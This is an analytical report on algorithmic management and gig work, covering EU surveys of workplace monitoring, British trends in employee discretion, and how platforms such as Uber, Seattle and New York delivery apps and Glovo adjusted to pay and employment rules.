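Workers report less. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in late 2024 and early 2025. The survey covers monitoring and algorithmic management separately. To measure algorithmic management, interviewers asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers typically do.

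The third survey is the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. It is based on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) analyses the answers of employees in the EU on whether computer programs monitor their performance, allocate their tasks or determine their working hours.

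| What the software does | OECD: managers | Joint Research Centre: EU workers | Eurofound: EU employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 67% of European firms have at least one tool | 37% have their working hours monitored | 19% have their performance monitored |
| Instructs | 69% of European firms have at least one tool | 24% have shifts allocated, 21% tasks | 18% have tasks allocated, 10% working hours |
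| Evaluates or rewards | 35% of European firms have at least one evaluation tool | 13% receive automatic points or prizes, 12% are ranked | Not covered |
| Penalises | 14% of firms in all six countries | 7% could have shifts cancelled over a low rating | Not covered |

The two surveys of workers differ most on scheduling, perhaps partly because of their wording. The Joint Research Centre asked whether shifts were "automatically allocated" through a device such as a phone or computer, while Eurofound asked whether a program determines workers' hours. Someone whose manager writes the rota and sends it through an app might say yes to the first question but no to the second.

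A single overall figure can obscure these differences. A study for the European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), used Eurofound's survey to estimate that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. Eurofound's three figures add up to 47%, so the estimate would require almost no overlap between the three groups. The study probably used a looser definition of algorithmic management. It also cites a survey in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management. Large firms use it more than small ones, so the share of firms using it can be much lower than the share of workers affected.

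Algorithmic management seems to be spreading in ordinary workplaces. In a 2022 pilot for the Joint Research Centre's survey, more than 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers had their working time allocated automatically. By 2024–2025, the shares were 23% in Germany and 32% in Spain. The pilot was exploratory, so the true increase may be smaller or larger.

### Monitoring, instruction and penalties

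The practices that gig workers complain about most are among the least common elsewhere. In the EU, 7% of workers said their shifts could be cancelled automatically after a low rating, which is the closest equivalent to deactivation. Only 4% said customer ratings determined which work they got. None of the three surveys has a separate question on dismissal by software, or on pay that an algorithm changes from one job to the next, so they don't measure how many employees face anything like Uber's dynamic pricing.

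Workplaces that use automatic systems to instruct workers do not always attach penalties to the instructions. In Finland, automatic systems assigned tasks to 35% of workers, but only 1% could lose shifts because of a rating. An Uber driver who ignores an instruction may risk more than a Finnish employee who does the same, because Uber also controls pay, ratings and access to work.

Online platform workers also report heavier monitoring than ordinary workers. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance. Platforms mainly used ratings to control the freelancers whom Wood and colleagues interviewed a decade earlier, but those freelancers lived on other continents and may have done different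 work.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped EU workers by the combination of monitoring and algorithmic management they experienced. About 2% were subject to every form. Another 7%, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, had their location or movements monitored and received automated direction. Both groups reported more stress and less autonomy than other workers. A further 9%, most often in finance and insurance, had their computer activity monitored and their performance evaluated automatically, but their working conditions were not significantly worse.

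On this evidence, findings about drivers apply more readily to warehouse and transport workers than to bank staff. But the survey includes only one interview with each person, so it cannot show that software reduced anyone's autonomy. Employers may have introduced the software mainly in jobs that already had little autonomy.

Ordinary firms also still have the middle managers that platforms largely did without. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and autonomy. According to De Micheli and colleagues, most current systems assist managers instead of fully automating their decisions. These findings are weak evidence against the original competition claim, which concerns managers. However, managers may misjudge their own autonomy, and firms could assist them at first and replace them later.

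### Thirty years of discretion at work in Britain

Britain has an unusually long record of how much discretion employees have. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues compare surveys of employees aged 20 to 60 from 1992 to 2024. Interviewers asked how much influence people had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and the quality standards they worked to. The researchers scored the answers from 4 ("a great deal") to 1 ("not much at all"), averaged them, and counted an average that rounded to 4 as high discretion.

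The share of employees with high discretion fell from 62% in 1992 to 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. It dropped sharply between 1992 and 2001, then stayed about level until 2012. The 2024 survey interviewed 2,824 people in this age group, too many for chance to explain the fall of ten percentage points since 2012. But the measure can make the loss of discretion look more complete than it was. A person who answers "a great deal" to one question and "a fair amount" to the other three averages 3.25, and so does not count as having high discretion.

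Almost two-thirds of the fall in workers' discretion since 1992 had happened by 2012, the year Uber started operating in London. If most of that earlier drop came before 2001, discretion fell by roughly two percentage points a year in the 1990s, more than twice as fast as after 2012. Platform-style algorithmic management cannot have caused the earlier decline. This makes it harder to attribute the decline after 2012 to software, because whatever caused the earlier one may have returned.

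Older kinds of software might still have contributed. *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management* traces many of today's tools to workplace surveillance that information technology had already accelerated, particularly in car manufacturing and call centres. However, British workers whose jobs use computers in more complex ways have tended to have more discretion.

The researchers have never settled on a cause. Gallie, Felstead and Green (2004), in *Changing patterns of task discretion in Britain*, found that the factors usually associated with discretion, such as skill, could not explain the first decline. They tentatively suggested competitive pressure, public sector reform and the growth of systems for holding staff accountable as causes. Two decades later, in an article for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, Gallie was still calling for an investigation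 into why employers had reduced participation.

If competitive pressure caused the decline in workers' discretion, that would fit the competition claim, even with no AI involved. But between 1997 and 2001 discretion fell faster in the public sector, where organisations face less competition. This suggests that targets and a change in management culture caused at least part of the decline.

The second decline only partly matches the spread of algorithmic management. It was especially marked among associate professionals, a group that includes many technicians, and Eurofound finds that algorithmic management is common among technicians across the EU. But the decline was also marked among care and sales staff, who are less exposed to algorithmic management.

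The share of employees in teams with significant influence over their own work fell from 22% in 2017 to 15% in 2024, so teams did not take over the decisions that individuals lost. Managers held more consultative meetings, but these gave employees little power. In 2024, 74% of employees had such meetings and only 28% thought they could influence decisions affecting their work.

The series supports the persistence claim better than most platform evidence does, because more than twenty years later British employees had not regained the discretion they lost in the 1990s. It also shows that discretion can stay low for decades while employers still need workers, so lasting low discretion is not by itself a sign that AI is displacing people.

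The trend across the EU is more mixed. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that its index of skills and discretion has improved since 2010, though the index also includes training and the use of skills. Employees also gained more control over their hours, but workers became less able to influence how their workplace organises work or to apply their own ideas. Software available in every country cannot by itself explain why trends in discretion differ between places.

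### How platforms differ from warehouses, call centres and offices

The table compares typical jobs. The last column gives the likely error in assuming that what happened to drivers and couriers will happen to the other workers.

| Feature | Drivers and couriers | Warehouses | Call centres | Offices | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Usually contractors | Employees and agency staff | Mostly employees | Mostly employees | Overstates loss of legal protection, understates control over hours |
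| Union presence | Usually weak | Varies | Varies | Varies | Overstates loss of voice |
| Ease of measuring the work | High | High | High for speed, lower for quality | Often low | Overstates control in offices |
| Ease of replacement by other workers | High | Fairly high | Fairly high | Lower in specialised jobs | Overstates loss of leverage |
| Ease of replacement by AI | Low without self-driving vehicles | Low without robots | High for routine enquiries | High for some tasks | Understates loss of leverage |

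Because gig workers are classed as contractors, evidence from platforms overstates some risks to employees and understates others. Employees usually have more protection against dismissal and low pay, so an employer may be unable to treat them as a platform treats drivers. In the EU, though, the most detailed safeguards on automated decisions cover only platform work. Employees also have much less freedom over their hours. According to Eurofound, 76% of self-employed workers in the EU have complete control over their working hours, compared with 6% of employees. Employers who pay by the hour also lose money when staff are idle, so a warehouse may have more reason than a platform to use software to speed people up.

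A union can change how an employer uses software without keeping it out. De Micheli and colleagues found that unionised workplaces often had more algorithmic management, perhaps because large employers are more likely to have both unions and algorithmic management. Among firms in the OECD survey that had not adopted any tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason in every country except the United States, where a lack of skills ranked second. WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table* reports that the share of union members in Britain who said their union had a great or fair amount of influence over how work was organised rose from 42% in 2001 to 51% in 2024. Employees generally lost individual discretion over the same period.

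Having a union or works council does not guarantee workers much say over algorithms, as the couriers at BiteFleet found. In a Finnish survey described by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about its algorithms or felt they could influence decisions about using them. Evidence from gig platforms probably overstates how much say employees elsewhere will lose, but by less than one would expect from the number of unions and consultative meetings.

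Software can manage a job more closely when the work is easy to measure. A delivery has a start, an end, a route and a rating, and a warehouse can count the items each person collects. A call centre can time every call but has more trouble judging whether the advice was good. The results of much office work take months to appear or depend on several people. Software has therefore probably had less control over office work than over gig work. The gap may narrow as AI gets better at assessing documents and conversations, so past experience in offices is also an uncertain guide to the future.

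How easily workers can be replaced matters most for the disempowerment argument. New drivers can join an app quickly, while an employer may need months to replace an experienced analyst. Platform evidence therefore understates the leverage skilled workers have when they compete with other people for their jobs. Replacement by AI is different, because a company needs a self-driving car to replace a driver but only software, such as Alibaba's AI agent, to take over routine enquiries. Call-centre and office workers could therefore lose their leverage before most drivers do, even if they have kept more discretion until now.

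## Pay and status rules and how platforms adjusted to them

When a new rule changes gig workers' pay or status, researchers can compare workers before and after it, or inside and outside the area it covers. These rough natural experiments mainly test the persistence claim. If companies can always recover the cost of a rule by changing their software or contracts, workers gain little from winning it.

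### New York's formula for drivers' pay

New York City has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. A study for the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission had found that 85% of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage (Glynn, 2025, *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules*). The commission sets a minimum for each trip. To cover the time drivers spend waiting and driving to pickups, it divides an amount for miles and minutes by the utilisation rate, which is the share of all drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger in the car. If drivers have passengers half the time, the minimum for each trip is twice that amount.

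Until mid-2025, the formula normally divided both the per-mile and per-minute amounts by a utilisation rate of 58%. If actual utilisation for a calendar year fell below 53%, the commission would use the actual rate from the following March. For a trip whose miles and minutes came to $10, the driver's minimum pay was $10 ÷ 0.58 = $17.24 at 58%, and would have been $10 ÷ 0.53 = $18.87 at 53%. A fall in utilisation from just above 53% to just below it would therefore have raised minimum pay by more than 9% for a year.

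Companies could keep utilisation up by taking on fewer new drivers, as predicted in the 2018 study, or by locking existing drivers out of the app when there were few passengers. Suppose drivers are logged in for 100 hours and have passengers for 52 of them. Locking them out for two of the idle hours raises utilisation from 52% to 52 ÷ 98 = 53.1%, although they carry no extra passengers. If the companies do this all year, the minimum for the $10 trip stays at $17.24.

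### The 2024 lockouts

Ride-hailing companies locked drivers out in 2019 and 2024, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) reports that Uber's second round of lockouts began in May 2024 and that some drivers' wages fell by as much as half.

Only the company and the driver know when a lockout happens, so Bloomberg News asked drivers for screenshots. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts* reports that nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 in three weeks. Lockouts occurred at practically every hour of the day. Uber locked out 81 drivers when it had guaranteed them access. More than 430 lockouts were near areas where prices were high because passengers outnumbered drivers, so low demand does not explain all of them.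 The drivers who responded were about 1% of the city's total and had a reason to complain, so the screenshots cannot show how often a typical driver lost access.

Neither company denied the lockouts. Uber said its only alternative was to remove some drivers altogether, and Lyft said it had already stopped taking on new drivers. Bloomberg estimated that without lockouts the companies would probably have had to pay drivers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

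The lockouts stopped Uber's drivers from choosing when to work, the freedom they seem to value most. New York's formula moved part of the cost of waiting from drivers to the companies, which responded by restricting drivers' hours. The commission also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which drivers shut out of one app crowd onto the other until it locks them out too. This is close to what the competition claim predicts, although the pressure came partly from the design of the rule.

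The city first tried a voluntary agreement. On 31 July 2024, Mayor Eric Adams announced that Uber would end lockouts by Labor Day, in early September, and that both Uber and Lyft would pause recruiting new drivers. In return, the companies avoided further regulation. Khafagy (2024), in *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*, reported that drivers were still sending journalists screenshots of lockouts the day after the deadline. Uber denied that any were taking place. According to Bloomberg, Uber ended its lockouts in early September and Lyft did so some time later.

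In 2025, the commission changed the formula itself.

| | Before August 2025 | Since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for minutes divided by | 58%, or the previous year's actual rate if that was below 53% | 53.3% |
| Pay for miles divided by | The same rate as minutes | 68.5%, the share of miles driven with a passenger |
| Changes to the rate | Automatic | Only after public consultation |
| Lockouts | No limit in the pay rules | 72 hours' notice, and no lockout for 16 hours after a driver logs in |

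Under the new formula, $10 of per-minute pay becomes $18.76 and $10 of per-mile pay becomes $14.60. The commission calculated the new percentages from a year of records that ended in April 2024, before the lockouts. A lockout no longer prevents an automatic pay rise, so the companies have lost their main reason to lock drivers out. They can still lock a driver out for a day if they give notice, and they need no notice if the driver has refused or cancelled too many trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

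The minimum pay for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes rose from $27.69 in early 2025 to about $29.07 that August. It is now $30.05, based on the current rates of $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). But the August 2025 change did not raise the minimum for every trip. According to the commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, the rate per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 while the rate per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659, so the minimum fell for any trip that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour.

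*Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (Do, 2025) reports that full-time drivers' median earnings before tax and expenses rose from $50,000 in 2019 to $63,000 in 2024. Do, who led the commission, credited the pay rules for the increase. But consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over the same period, so most of the increase only kept up with inflation.

Fixing the percentages also removed a penalty for having too many drivers, because extra idle time no longer automatically raises minimum pay. By December 2025, Uber was admitting new drivers from a waiting list of roughly 10,000 (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise*). Industry-wide utilisation was 54.8% over the first part of that year, slightly above the new fixed rate of 53.3%. If it drops well below that rate, drivers will again go unpaid for some of their waiting time until the commission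 changes the rule.

### Seattle's minimum for each delivery

In January 2024, Seattle began requiring delivery platforms to pay workers at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile for each delivery, or $5 if that was higher. The rates apply only to the time and miles between accepting an order and completing it. Tips do not count towards the minimum.

An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied the rule's effects in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, using Gridwise records from August 2023 to July 2024. They compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the rule with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, where no such minimum applied. Pay in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so a gap that opened in January 2024 was probably due to the rule. The main results are for couriers who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month.

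The companies paid the new minimum. Average base pay for a delivery in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52. The couriers in the study gained less because they also worked in nearby areas that the rule did not cover. Their base pay rose by $4.09 per delivery, but their tips fell by $1.51. Counting tips and other payments, their average earnings per delivery rose by $3.56 from $10.37.

They also made 26% fewer deliveries a month. Pay per delivery rose by about a third, so the two changes nearly cancelled out (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99). Monthly earnings rose in the first month, then returned to their previous level. Couriers' hours did not clearly fall, although the estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the wait between deliveries grew by about five minutes, roughly doubling, and couriers drove further between jobs. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that couriers were driving towards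 areas with more restaurants, at their own expense.

An and colleagues think new couriers explain much of this. Higher pay per delivery attracts more couriers, who split the available orders until they earn no more per hour than before. Within three months, couriers who had started after the rule were making most of Seattle's deliveries, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. Research on Uber's own fare increases found the same pattern. Customers also ordered less after DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders.

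Some of the loss came from the companies' own decisions. Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout, and tips fell most on those two apps. An and colleagues calculate that couriers' monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had held steady. They raise the possibility that the companies wanted to turn couriers against the rule and get it repealed. If so, the effects might improve once the companies accepted the rule as permanent. The companies may simply have wanted to make the new fees less off-putting to customers.

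The study covers only six months after the change, and Gridwise's users are about a tenth of the state's platform drivers. Grubhub's *PayUp's Broken Promises* reports much worse results, with waiting up by about 110 minutes per delivery and earnings per hour online down 36%. But Grubhub opposes the rule, and a courier waiting for one app may be delivering for another.

### New York's minimum for couriers

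New York's minimum hourly pay for restaurant couriers, which the city began enforcing in December 2023, had much better results. The rate is currently $22.13 before tips. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reports that average earnings, including tips, rose from $10.48 an hour to $27.32 by July 2026. Weekly orders still grew, from 2.6 million to 3.3 million.

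However, the apps limited who could work. Couriers protested login restrictions in March 2024. A city spokesperson told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that there were no mass lockouts, but that some apps had begun scheduling couriers for shifts. According to Streetsblog NYC, some couriers said a few months later that confusing scheduling rules kept them from earning the minimum. Uber said the city had 12,000 fewer delivery workers, the outlet also reported.

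These limits may help explain why hourly earnings rose in New York when monthly earnings did not in Seattle. In An and colleagues' model, a minimum for each task raises earnings only if something keeps large numbers of new workers from joining. New York's apps did this by restricting when couriers could log in. The hourly average leaves out anyone without access, so it overstates the gain for couriers as a whole. The city also compares pay before and after the rule without a control group, and it has an interest in showing that its rule worked. But its estimate of the total increase in couriers' pay, more than $2 billion, is too large to have gone only to a few well-placed couriers.

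Uber Eats and DoorDash also changed their tipping screens in the week the minimum took effect. New Yorkers could tip only after checkout, through a separate process that was easy to miss. The average tip fell from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. On apps that still offered tipping at checkout, the average was $2.17. The city estimates that couriers had lost $554 million in tips by mid-2025, equal to nearly half of the $1.2 billion increase in their pay. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026) reports that the apps had raised their fees to cover the minimum and moved the tip so that orders would look cheaper.

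The city council responded with a law that requires apps to offer tipping before or during checkout, with a button for at least 10%. Uber Eats and DoorDash sued to block it, but the city began enforcing it on 26 January 2026. Average tips rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before enforcement to $2.29 in the four weeks after. They remained well below $3.66, partly because the apps did not have to restore their old screens and sometimes suggested smaller tips in New York than elsewhere.

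The city extended the minimum to about 26,000 grocery couriers at the same time. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that large apps and intermediaries have since found another way around the minimum, and that the city plans new pay requirements in 2027 for all contracted delivery workers. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon are also suing over a law that would make them more open about why they remove workers.

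### Which hours count in Britain

Britain's dispute is about the same unpaid waiting that New York's formula tries to cover. The drivers in the 2021 Uber case won a ruling that waiting counts as work, but Uber still leaves it out when it measures working time.

After dynamic pricing began, the drivers in the British trip records spent about 53% of their logged-in time on jobs. A minimum wage of £12 an hour that applied only to time on jobs would therefore have guaranteed them £6.36 for each hour logged in.

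Uber drivers' average pay was well above £12 an hour before vehicle costs, even with waiting time included. Uber could therefore meet a minimum wage that excludes waiting time without raising most drivers' pay, but one that includes it might help drivers with high costs or long waits. Counting all waiting time is difficult in practice because a driver can wait on two apps at once, and it is unclear which company should pay. New York's formula avoids this problem by spreading the cost of waiting over every trip.

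### How Glovo came to employ its couriers

In 2021, Spain became the first EU country to require delivery platforms to treat their riders as employees, with sick leave and protection against dismissal. Deliveroo left the country days before this "Rider Law" took effect. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Spanish delivery app Glovo hired the riders for its online supermarkets but kept its restaurant couriers as freelancers, under new terms that the company said gave them more autonomy. The law gave Glovo a reason to offer couriers more discretion, because workers who make more of their own decisions look less like employees.

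The government did not accept this arrangement. Its labour ministry fined Glovo a total of €205 million, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, and rival companies complained of unfair competition. In December 2024, Glovo announced it would employ all its couriers. Its German owner, Delivery Hero, expected this to reduce profit by about €100 million in 2025. It also estimated that Glovo's freelance model could cost between €440 million and €770 million in fines, social security payments and other claims, according to WageIndicator's *Glovo decides to move to employment based model for delivery riders* (2024).

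Glovo may have changed course because of the size of its possible liabilities. If employing couriers costs €100 million a year, those liabilities equalled four to eight years of compliance costs. Resisting may have looked profitable in 2021, when the company could still hope for weak enforcement, but the possible liabilities grew with every year of delay.

Glovo directly employed more than 14,000 couriers in 2025. In March 2026, it announced layoffs in about 60 cities, and couriers went on strike for three days. The company said the cuts were necessary to avoid closure. Eurofound's *Glovo, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2026) describes the settlement, which kept the service running in nine cities where it had been due to close. Couriers who lost their jobs would receive at least 37 days' pay for each year of service, four days more than the legal maximum for unfair dismissal.

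The layoffs fit the companies' warning that employing workers would mean fewer jobs, although Glovo might have cut its service in those cities anyway. As employees, Glovo's couriers had severance pay and a union that could bargain over the closures, whereas Tish had no one to negotiate for her when Handy closed her account. The couriers were still demanding a collective agreement on their working conditions, so employee status had not yet given them much say over everyday rules.

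### Employees of a subcontractor

A company can also comply with an employment rule by paying another firm to employ the couriers. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call subcontracting a structural problem in German food delivery and support a ban on subcontracted labour in the industry. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states in federal lawmaking, called for platforms to employ their workers directly as Germany prepared to apply the EU's new platform work directive.

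Subcontracting could weaken couriers' collective voice even if they keep every individual right of an employee. BiteFleet's works councils could negotiate over shifts and sick pay because the company that ran the app also employed the couriers. A subcontractor may have no power to change the app, and the platform can end the contract if the subcontractor's workers become expensive. Couriers would then be able to bargain with their employer but not with the company that makes the important decisions.

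### Whether the rules were absorbed or improved

One way to read this record is that companies adjust to new rules in ways that weaken them. They can redesign a tipping screen within a week, while New York took more than two years to respond. Rules against lockouts came about six years after the first lockouts. Workers rarely get back what they lose in the meantime. If AI helps companies find and exploit gaps in the rules faster, and governments do not speed up as well, workers will lose more during these delays.

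The companies also influenced the rules. Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* reports that New York reduced a planned pay increase for drivers in 2025. On the commission's sample trip, the increase fell from 5.85% to about 5%. Critics of Mayor Adams said he had also weakened the courier minimum under pressure from lobbyists. This gives the influence claim some support, but the companies won reductions and delays and did not stop either minimum.

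On the other reading, governments learned from each adjustment by the platforms. New York City's drivers have had a minimum pay rate for more than seven years, despite a court challenge from Lyft, and the city has since removed the main incentive for lockouts. Couriers recovered part of their tips. In Spain, Glovo abandoned the freelance model it had defended for more than three years. These gains count against a strong version of the persistence claim, in which companies eventually take back whatever workers win.

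The second reading fits New York and Spain better, but both are favourable cases because New York requires companies to hand over detailed data and Spain was willing to impose very large fines. A government with less information or determination might never have noticed the gaps. Seattle fits neither reading well, because the companies did pay the minimum and competition from new couriers cancelled much of the benefit. This is common in markets anyone can enter, and it would happen even if people made the decisions that software now makes.

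The rules also did more for pay and job security than for workers' discretion. New York's couriers earn more per hour but have less freedom to choose their hours, and Spanish couriers went from freelancers to employees. Drivers in New York have a modest say because they can comment publicly before the commission changes the utilisation rate. Uber and Lyft have the same right, and used it to obtain the smaller increase in 2025.

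## The 2021 driver shortage and other times companies gave ground

In New York, Seattle and Spain, new rules forced platforms to pay workers more. In 2021, American ride-hailing companies paid drivers more without a new rule, because they could not find enough of them. Scarcity gives workers structural power, so the shortage is a good test of what workers can gain from that power while platforms still depend on people.

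### Too few drivers

Passengers disappeared when the pandemic began, and many drivers stopped working. When cities reopened in 2021, passengers returned faster than drivers. Uber had 3.5 million active drivers and couriers worldwide in the first quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Prepare to pay more for Uber and Lyft rides*. Gridwise estimated that the number of American ride-hailing drivers was 25% below its pre-pandemic level in January and 11% below it in May. CNBC Africa's *Why Uber And Lyft Rides Got So Expensive* (2021) reported a larger gap, with drivers about 40% below capacity in early July, but that figure probably compares drivers with demand for rides.

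A ride cost 37% more in March 2021 than a year before, and 40% more in April, according to the research firm Rakuten Intelligence. A passenger in Miami who expected a car within five minutes waited 19. By August, fares in some cities were 79% above pre-pandemic levels, according to Gridwise figures in WHYY's *Lyft and Uber prices are high*. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called outside estimates exaggerated and said fares had risen 30% and drivers' pay 37%.

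Some drivers stayed away because they feared infection. They could afford to because a temporary federal programme paid unemployment benefits to contractors, who normally get none. For a few months, American drivers had support that did not depend on accepting the next job, which Pablo, the Deliveroo rider in Berlin, had lost when he went freelance.

### Bonuses instead of higher rates

In April 2021, Uber announced a $250 million "stimulus" of bonuses and earnings guarantees for new and existing drivers. Lyft spent $100 million on driver incentives in the first quarter. After blocking drivers from joining its app for months, Lyft offered $800 to those who returned and $2,000 to new drivers in some cities, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021). Many drivers wanted higher rates instead, but neither company offered them.

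Pay rose anyway, because drivers spent less time waiting and earned more from surges in demand. Gridwise recorded an increase from $18 an hour in January to $25 in May. Uber's *Getting Drivers Back on the Road* (2021) gives median earnings in 15 areas for drivers who spent 20 hours a week on the app. They ranged from $22.65 an hour in Orlando to $37.44 in New York City, before tips, expenses and any money from the stimulus. Uber told drivers to take advantage of these earnings because it expected pay to return to pre-pandemic levels as more people started driving.

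The economist Marshall Steinbaum told The Markup that the companies were using bonuses to avoid raising pay for existing drivers, which he considered a sign of monopsony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a city each drive 20 hours a week and a company needs 100 more. Raising everyone's pay by $2 an hour to attract them would cost an extra $44,000 a week. Giving each new driver a $2,000 bonus would cost $200,000 once. The bonuses are cheaper if the company needs the new drivers for more than about five weeks, and they don't leave it with a higher hourly rate to cut later.

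The gains were also uneven. Hector Castellanos, who drove about 12 hours a day in California, said he was making the same as before. Uber had offered him no bonus, and Lyft had paid him just one, $180 for completing 90 rides. Most of the dozen or so Los Angeles drivers who spoke to NPR said they were earning more, but that the extra money came from bonuses for reaching trip quotas. Harry Campbell, who surveys drivers for his website The Rideshare Guy, said Uber was keeping most of the increase in fares, because it paid drivers for time and distance plus a bonus at busy times. The Colorado trip records support him, since Uber's take rate there peaked around the same time. Drivers could therefore earn more per hour during the shortage while getting a smaller share of what passengers paid.

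The shortage eased within months. In Uber's *Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Khosrowshahi told investors that the number of active American drivers had risen by more than 65% since January. Surge pricing had become nearly half as common, and average waits were below five minutes. Uber had already reduced its incentives considerably, though drivers' earnings remained near record levels because they spent less time idle. He also reported ten consecutive weeks of growth in driver numbers, which began roughly when the federal unemployment programme ended. Drivers may have come back both because the pay had improved and because their alternatives had become worse.

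### Destination and pay before acceptance

Uber's largest concession on information came after the worst of the shortage. It had tested Upfront Fares, which show drivers the pay and destination before they accept a trip, in a few cities. In July 2022, Uber announced that it would extend them to most of the United States over the coming months, along with Trip Radar, a list of nearby requests (Khosrowshahi, 2022, *Only on Uber*). Uber was still planning to add more locations in 2025.

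Khosrowshahi said the changes came from listening to drivers, and that in the pilot cities passengers had waited less and drivers had completed more trips. Axios' *Uber expands trip transparency for drivers* (2022) linked the announcement to criticism of how Uber supported drivers and to growing competition for gig workers. The shortage may have started this effort, but Uber was no longer short of drivers, and four days after the announcement it reported a record number.

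Upfront Fares also made it easier for Uber to let drivers choose their trips. Under fixed rates for time and distance, a driver who can see that a trip has a long pickup and a short ride has good reason to decline it. Under Upfront Fares, Uber offers more for the request with the longest pickup in the area, so it can make an unattractive trip worth accepting. Drivers gained information about each job, but Uber now controls the price, and a driver who declines a bad offer has no influence over how Uber calculates the next one.

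### Driver numbers and pay since 2022

By April 2022, Uber had 70% more active drivers in the United States and Canada than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2022). Lyft reported a 40% increase for the first quarter. Bellon reported for Reuters that in May, Uber said it expected to keep attracting drivers without significant extra incentives, while Lyft's shares fell 26% after it said it needed to pay more. Uber had an advantage in recruiting because people could switch between carrying passengers and delivering food.

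In August, Uber announced that 5 million people worldwide were earning money through its platform, more than before the pandemic. According to CFO Dive, 70% of new American drivers gave inflation as a reason for joining. People needed the work more because living costs had risen, but the work itself had not improved. By late 2025, Uber had 9.4 million drivers and couriers (Uber, 2025).

Hourly pay fell as drivers returned, then partly recovered. The table combines Gridwise's 2021 figures with those from two later Gridwise reports, *The State of Gig Driver Pay* (2023) and one from 2026. The last column adjusts the pay figures for inflation using the US consumer price index.

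| Period | Average gross pay per hour, US ride-hailing | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | $18 | About $22 |
| May 2021 | $25 | About $30 |
| January 2022 | About $21 | About $24 |
| March 2022 | Almost $24 | About $27 |
| September 2023 | Just over $20 | About $21 |
| 2025 | $23.88 | $23.88 |

After inflation, drivers in 2025 earned about a fifth less per hour than at the height of the shortage, but slightly more than in January 2021. Gridwise's users change over time, so small differences between years may not reflect real changes in pay. City figures also suggest a fall. HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025) put Uber drivers' gross earnings in 2024 at $29.35 an hour in Chicago and $27.83 in Philadelphia. Uber's medians for April 2021 were $30.49 and $32.60. Consumer prices rose by about 17% in between, so if the two sources measured earnings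 in the same way, real pay fell by roughly 18% in Chicago and 27% in Philadelphia.

The level of pay depends even more on what one counts. In August 2022, Khosrowshahi said drivers were making $37 per "utilized hour", which leaves out time spent waiting for a request (Axios, *Uber hits record number of drivers and couriers amid elevated inflation*, 2022). UC Berkeley (2024) studied drivers' whole shifts in January 2022 and subtracted their expenses, the payroll taxes an employer would have paid, and the value of benefits that employees must receive. On that measure, the median passenger driver in California earned $7.63 an hour with tips.

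Couriers saw a similar decline. According to Food On Demand's *2026 gig mobility report shows trends shaping the gig economy* (2026), their average hourly pay was $14.66 in late 2025, down from almost $16 at its 2022 peak. They spent 59% of their working time on deliveries, compared with about 68% in 2019 and 2020. Ryan Green, Gridwise's chief executive, said there had been too many delivery workers since about 2021, as people turned to gig work to cover rising costs.

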